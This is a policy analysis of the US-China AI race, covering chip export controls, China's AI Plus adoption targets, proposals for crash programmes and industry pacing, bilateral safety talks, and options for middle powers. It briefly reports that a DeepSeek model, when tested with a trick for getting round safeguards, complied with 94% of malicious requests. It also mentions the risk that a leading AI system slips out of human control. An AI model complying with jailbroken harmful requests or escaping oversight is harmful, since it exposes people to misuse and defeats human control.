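The five biggest American investors in AI may spend about 250 times as much on capital projects in 2026 as the federal government spent on non-defence AI research in fiscal 2025. The two figures measure different things, but the gap is wide enough to show that Washington contributes mainly through rules, permits and diplomacy. If investors lost patience, the government could maintain the current pace of AI development only by providing hundreds of billions of dollars itself.

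The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 aims to remove regulations that slow developers down, speed up data centre construction, encourage open-weight models and export American chips, models and software as a package. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (2025) describes it as a plan to compete with China for market share, but adds that American officials were still fighting over the strategy with each decision.

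Mazarr and Agachi (2025) argue in the RAND paper *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* that the United States still lacks a comprehensive strategy, and that plans focused on the technology don't fully address the upheaval it will cause. They compare six archetypal strategies and identify several "no-regret" steps that could serve as a foundation. Like Ding, they expect national power to come from applying AI to thousands of tasks in business, government and the armed forces, a process that may take longer than enthusiasts claim.

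The Action Plan's export drive suits a plateau, when countries compete for customers. In a stall, shareholders would bear most of the direct losses, but American companies would struggle to charge high prices once free Chinese models caught up.

In a takeoff, the United States would be in a race whose pace its government had chosen not to limit. After meeting Xi Jinping in September 2026, Trump said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes" and claimed a lead of at least a year, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Graylin estimates the lead at two or three months. If Graylin is right, American companies have much less room for caution than Trump believes.

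### Export controls as a bet on slow catch-up

Chip controls succeed if China can't get enough advanced chips elsewhere and if computing power largely decides who leads in AI. Until recently, the controls had a large gap because American law covered the sale of chips but not their rental over the internet. A Chinese company could therefore train a model on restricted chips in a Malaysian data centre.

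The Commerce Department moved to close that gap on 16 November 2026. Under the new rule, which applies worldwide, a supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that gives a Chinese-headquartered company more than a set amount of computing power, as explained in The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The limit equals about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

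The rule also covers chips already abroad. A data centre that starts renting them to Chinese companies above the limit needs permission, and one that was already doing so has 90 days to get a licence. Suppliers need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the user's parent company is American. The rule also formally ended the Biden administration's unenforced AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into tiers.

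The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that rented foreign data centres would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7%, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*.

Suppose perfect enforcement removed both, or about 40% of the total. The loss would set China back about five months if its computing power would otherwise have grown 3.3-fold a year, the worldwide rate for chips that Cunningham and colleagues cite, or about nine months if it would only have doubled each year. Either delay is longer than Graylin's gap of two or three months, though a delay in computing power may not delay capability by the same amount. Enforcement will also be imperfect, and officials will judge licence applications case by case.

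People who study the controls disagree about what the earlier rounds achieved. *2028* (2026), a policy paper by the AI company Anthropic, calls them "incredibly successful". It cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027, and notes that executives at Chinese laboratories complain about the shortage. In Brookings' *How will AI influence US-China relations in the next 5 years?*, Ryan Hass argues that the controls have driven Chinese firms to replace American products. He accepts that China wanted self-reliance before 2022 but thinks the controls made its effort larger and faster. He also thinks that by imposing them, Washington gave up a threat it could have used later to deter an attack on Taiwan.

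Each side can explain why Chinese models have stayed close. Anthropic credits smuggled chips, rented data centres and copied outputs, as well as Chinese talent. Melanie Sisson, writing in the same Brookings collection as Hass, sees DeepSeek's success under the controls as a warning that their effect is limited. While Chinese companies can still get around the controls, it is hard to tell who is right. The November rule could settle part of the argument if the government enforces it. Once Chinese companies lose their rented chips, the case for controls will be much stronger if they fall further behind over the next two years, and much weaker if they keep pace. Officials could write down now how much change they expect, so that neither side can reinterpret the results to fit its view.

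Several participants have something to gain. Nvidia would sell more chips if the controls were looser, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposes strict ones. Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies that the controls restrict. Sullivan helped introduce the controls he now assesses with his matrix, and justified them at the time as a way to "maintain as large a lead as possible".

The payoff table shows why a government might keep the controls despite serious drawbacks. For a follower, each percentage point added to the chance of winning a takeoff is worth 15. If the controls added five points, they would be worth 75 in a takeoff, or 22.5 after weighting by a 30% chance of takeoff. The plateau payoff contributes only 7.5 to the follower's total, so a trade dispute would have to be very damaging to outweigh the benefit. But each point added to the chance of catastrophe subtracts 45.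 If the controls frightened Chinese developers into skipping safety tests, and this raised the chance of catastrophe by 1.7 points, the benefit would disappear.

China can also restrict supplies. It produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium, a metal used in semiconductors, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). In December 2024 it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in retaliation for chip controls, then suspended the ban as part of a trade truce. Its foreign ministry condemned the new rule as "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). A week later, on 24 November 2026, Beijing extended the suspension to 27 January, which keeps the ban available as a threat while avoiding, for now, the consequences of reimposing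 it.

The controls work only if Washington keeps them in place for years, which is doubtful. Trump has suggested that Chinese companies might be able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in a few years, when newer ones have overtaken them, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. Such sales would bring Nvidia revenue and might slow China's move to its own chips, but they would give Chinese developers computing power that the controls were meant to deny them.

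### Is China racing or following?

China's main official commitment is AI Plus, a policy the State Council issued in August 2025 to spread AI through industry, science, consumer products and public services. It aims for AI agents and AI-enabled devices to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. These adoption targets don't include a date for building AGI.

The best-known American case that China is racing comes from the Special Competitive Studies Project's *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, an early 2025 memo to the president. The memo cites two state-backed institutes that openly aim to build AGI, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. It adds that Xi wants China to lead the world in AI by 2030 and that the government has pledged well over $100 billion to the chip industry since the mid-2010s.

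This shows that China wants to be strong in AI, but it is weak evidence that the state is racing to build AGI. The 2030 goal dates from 2017, five years before ChatGPT. The chip programme began even earlier, and China would want its own chips for phones, cars and missiles even if it had no interest in AGI. Two research institutes are also a much smaller effort than the Manhattan Project.

More recent evidence is mixed. According to Anthropic, China's armed forces are using DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles, and Chinese laboratories have begun to keep their best models private. A country that only wanted to spread AI would have less reason to keep its best models private, though a company might do so just to make money.

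China may be following because it has no choice, which weakens the opposite reading. Anthropic says Chinese laboratories lack both the chips and the money to compete at the frontier. A government in that position would promote adoption and cheap models even if it badly wanted to race.

China's reason for following rather than racing matters for American policy. If China follows because it lacks chips, selling it more could start a race. If it follows by choice, further restrictions could persuade it that it needs superintelligence for protection. Both explanations fit the AI Plus targets, so Washington can't use those targets to decide whether to tighten or loosen chip controls.

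How Beijing allocates scarce chips would be better evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an American analyst thinks the two explanations are equally likely. The analyst puts the chance that Beijing will assign a large share of its new chips to a single training project at 40% if it wants to race and 5% if it doesn't. If Beijing did this, the analyst's estimate of the chance that it wants to race should rise from 50% to 89%. If it didn't, the estimate should fall only to 39%, because a government that wanted to race might still be short of chips or hiding the project.

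On current evidence, China's government appears to be following the leaders in AI while paying for the means to race later, and Chinese companies appear to be racing already, as hard as their chips allow. This approach suits a plateau, when cheap models and a large manufacturing base matter most. It is also fairly safe in a stall, although officials who must meet adoption targets might make firms buy tools that don't work. It is dangerous in a takeoff, because American companies could stop Chinese developers from copying their best systems just as AI began to improve fastest.

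### Pressing the lead

Anthropic bases its advice on two scenarios for 2028, when it expects transformative AI to have arrived. In one, the United States has tightened chip controls, stopped large-scale distillation and promoted American AI abroad. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones and the lead is growing, which gives democracies time to set rules and more influence over China on safety. In the other, loopholes in chip controls and distillation remain open. Chinese models are only a few months behind, Beijing deploys them faster, and data centres built by Huawei and Alibaba spread through poorer countries because they are cheap and good enough.

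The paper argues that a close race would be bad for safety because companies would skip tests and governments would hesitate to regulate. It also gives reasons to care who is ahead. Only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. When American government testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, while American models complied with 8%.

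The two scenarios leave out several futures that could change the recommendation. China might catch up despite tight controls, or retaliate hard enough to disrupt American chip production. The United States might gain a two-year lead and lose control of its own system. AI progress might also level off. On the plateau curve used earlier, two years after the leader reached halfway to the ceiling, a 12-month lead would make it only 1.1 times as capable as the follower. Winning that lead would take years of costly enforcement, and the advantage would be small by then.

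Anthropic sells models in competition with cheaper Chinese ones, and all three of its proposals would help its business. That doesn't make them wrong, but it is a reason to look for evidence from people who wouldn't profit. To its credit, Anthropic rejects the idea in the paper that one side can win for good. It expects a continuing contest in building models, using them at home, selling them abroad and staying politically stable. In that case, however, the United States would have to keep paying to renew its lead.

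The Special Competitive Studies Project goes much further and wants the government itself to pursue AI at speed through several parallel programmes modelled on the Manhattan Project. These include an AGI computing cluster on a military base near Washington, run by a general. The National Security Council would also prepare options to "destroy, disrupt, or delay" hostile AGI systems. In its memo, the group promises that this would be affordable and could secure American dominance "for the next century".

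That promise depends on a lasting lead, but the memo doesn't consider how China would respond to several American crash programmes and a plan to attack AGI systems. Eric Schmidt, who chairs the organisation, is a former head of Google and invests in technology companies. Soon after the memo appeared, he, Hendrycks and Wang published the paper arguing that rivals would sabotage an aggressive bid to dominate through AI. By that reasoning, the memo's programmes would be an obvious target for sabotage.

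### Pacing the frontier

In September 2026, four months after *2028* came out, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the industry's pace and seeking cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first of these whatever others did, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match it.

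The two positions are compatible if the purpose of a lead is to allow time for safety work. Suppose American companies alone halved their speed, while Chinese companies continued at the Americans' former pace. The three-month lead in Graylin's figures would then last six months, and the 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic wants would last two to four years.

Beijing may see it differently, since the company first asked Washington to push China further behind and then called for restraint. The model by Roussel and colleagues suggests that a country so far behind would be less willing to pause. Widening the American lead and then limiting the pace of frontier development might therefore work as US policy but fail as an opening offer in negotiations with China.

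Amodei's interests are mixed. Anthropic would give up growth by slowing down, which makes his call more credible than another request for government help. But coordinated pacing could also protect the leading companies from smaller competitors, and Anthropic has filed to list its shares. Embedded evaluators are the part of his proposal that depends least on trusting him. They would be useful whether AI progress stalls, plateaus or takes off, and would help rivals see whether a company was keeping to an agreed speed.

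Other critics of the race question whether there is anything to win. The AI Frontiers commentary points out that American and Chinese officials haven't settled whether victory means military superiority, economic dominance or a larger sphere of influence. Each goal calls for a different policy, since a government expecting a war fought with AI would restrict access to its models, while one seeking market share would sell them as widely as it could. Hass, who advised President Obama on China, expects the two countries to develop AI side by side, with neither gaining a decisive edge.

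The critics are probably right if AI progress plateaus, but Hass's evidence is weaker for a takeoff. He relies mainly on the gap between Chinese and American benchmark scores, which shrank from 9.3% in 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. Those figures predate METR's report that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. A gap that closes during steady progress can also open again if the leader's systems start to improve themselves. The critics have shown that "winning" needs a definition, but they haven't ruled out that a lead could be decisive.

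### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

After the September summit, the US and Chinese governments announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents to each other. The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese version of the announcement, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), is nearly identical but uses the name "AI Dialogue". Trump uses "super intelligence" as a new name for AI in general, so the title doesn't mean that the two countries are negotiating over systems that surpass people.

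In a speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the new chip rule. Bessent then said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese state newspaper Global Times gives a more general account in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), in which Xi calls for coordination on safety risks and for AI to remain under human control.

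None of these statements commits either country to train more slowly or admit inspectors, so neither has yet bet on an agreed slowdown. The measures they have started require few resources and are useful whether AI progress stalls, plateaus or takes off. An incident channel could stop a government from mistaking an accident for sabotage, and engineers who have compared testing methods would be better prepared to design inspections.

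The chip dispute could still end the talks. An economist quoted in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* says officials in Beijing know that the Trump administration is divided over chip controls and are relying on Xi's relationship with Trump to prevent more. An understanding that depends so much on two men may not last until it is needed, since Trump has about two years left in office.

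### What middle powers can do

Other governments have made smaller bets. The European Commission said in February 2025 that it aimed to mobilise €200 billion for AI, much of it private, including €20 billion for very large computing centres. Britain announced a plan in January 2025 to expand its public computing capacity twentyfold by 2030, and its AI Security Institute tests frontier models. The United Arab Emirates agreed in May 2025 to host a five-gigawatt AI campus with American partners. India approved about $1.25 billion in 2024 for a programme that includes cheap computing for local developers.

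The European and Indian plans suit a plateau, when local firms could adapt good models to local needs. In a stall, Europe would have more idle equipment than India, and neither could expect its programme to keep up with a takeoff. Britain's testing institute costs little and matters most if AI becomes dangerous. The Emirates have tied themselves more closely to one supplier. Their campus would be valuable in a plateau and perhaps in a takeoff, but only while Washington keeps approving the chip exports.

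A country that wants access to the best AI systems can *align* with a superpower. If Washington treated frontier AI as a military secret, it would share the technology only with countries it needed and trusted. The AI Frontiers commentary compares such partners to America's closest intelligence allies. They would have to guard model weights and enforce American export rules. They might also lose Chinese customers, and they would share the consequences if America's sprint to develop AI went wrong.

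Staying *neutral* works best when both superpowers mainly want to sell AI, because a country can then buy from whoever offers the better deal. That can change quickly, as it did for the five countries in the November rule. Data centres in Southeast Asia had built a business renting American chips to Chinese companies, until Washington decided that the region was a weak point in its controls. American-owned companies there can avoid the new licences by filing monthly reports, but local ones can't. Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres will have to disclose chip imports and power use. This may help with licence applications, since American officials will consider each country's own controls when judging them.

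A few countries can *specialise in a chokepoint*, a product that others need and can't easily replace. The Netherlands has ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan has TSMC, which makes most of those chips. China's mineral controls helped force Washington to back down in the 2025 trade war, so a chokepoint can work even against a superpower. But using a chokepoint gives customers a reason to find another supplier, as American chip controls may have done in China. Having one can also make a country a target, as Rendall and colleagues fear for Taiwan.

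Countries that don't control a chokepoint can insure against both outcomes by keeping enough computing power at home to run open-weight models, buying from both America and China, and strengthening their cyber defences. Nobody can withdraw a model that a government has already downloaded, but new ones aren't guaranteed. Chinese laboratories are keeping more of their best work private, and Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* that Chinese developers fear American restrictions on their open models.

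The choice between these options depends on whether a superpower would accept a latecomer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that privileged access to frontier AI is worth 100 points to a country if it turns out to be vital, and nothing otherwise. Aligning loses the country 5 points but guarantees access. Insurance loses it 2 points and leaves a 60% chance of getting access later. Neutrality loses nothing but rules out access. If p is the chance that access turns out to be vital, the expected values of the three options are 100p − 5, 60p − 2 and 0.

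Neutrality is best when p is below about 3%, insurance between 3% and 7.5%, and alignment above 7.5%. If the chance of late entry were 90% instead of 60%, insurance would be best until p reached 30%. A middle power could therefore gain more from negotiating a right to join later than from improving its forecasts of AI progress. That right would have to survive a change of government in Washington, and the US has just scrapped the Biden administration's system for deciding which countries could buy American chips.

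### The bets side by side

| Strategy | Main assumption | Evidence for it | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| American companies sprint, with few federal limits | Being first brings large gains, and companies can manage the danger | Fast revenue growth; METR's finding of faster research at Anthropic | A takeoff that no one controls |
| American chip controls | China catches up slowly without American chips | Huawei's low output; complaints from Chinese laboratories | China replaces the chips, retaliates and takes more risks to catch up |
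| American exports of chips and models | Foreign customers will stay with the system they adopt first | Ding's historical cases, which support wide use more than early sales | Cheap Chinese systems win the customers anyway |
| China's AI Plus | AI progress is slow enough for a follower to keep up | Chinese models have stayed within months of the frontier | A takeoff in which American companies hide their best systems |
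| Government crash programmes | A lead in AGI lasts, and rivals can't stop it | Little beyond China's declared ambitions | Sabotage, war or loss of control |
| Pacing the frontier | Rivals join in, or are far enough behind to wait for | OpenAI's promise to match Anthropic on evaluators | An unsafe rival takes the lead |
| Alignment with a superpower | The patron stays ahead and keeps sharing | American-owned companies are exempt from the new licences in five countries | The patron cuts off access or draws its ally into a war |
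| Neutrality | Both superpowers would rather sell AI than restrict it | Southeast Asia's business with Chinese companies before November 2026 | Both sides restrict access at once |
| Supply-chain chokepoint | Customers can't find a substitute quickly | The effect of China's mineral controls in 2025 | Customers find a substitute, or a rival seizes or destroys the factories |
| Insurance against both outcomes | Good open models stay available, and late entry remains possible | Chinese open-weight models have followed the frontier closely | A takeoff makes open models obsolete and closes the door to latecomers |
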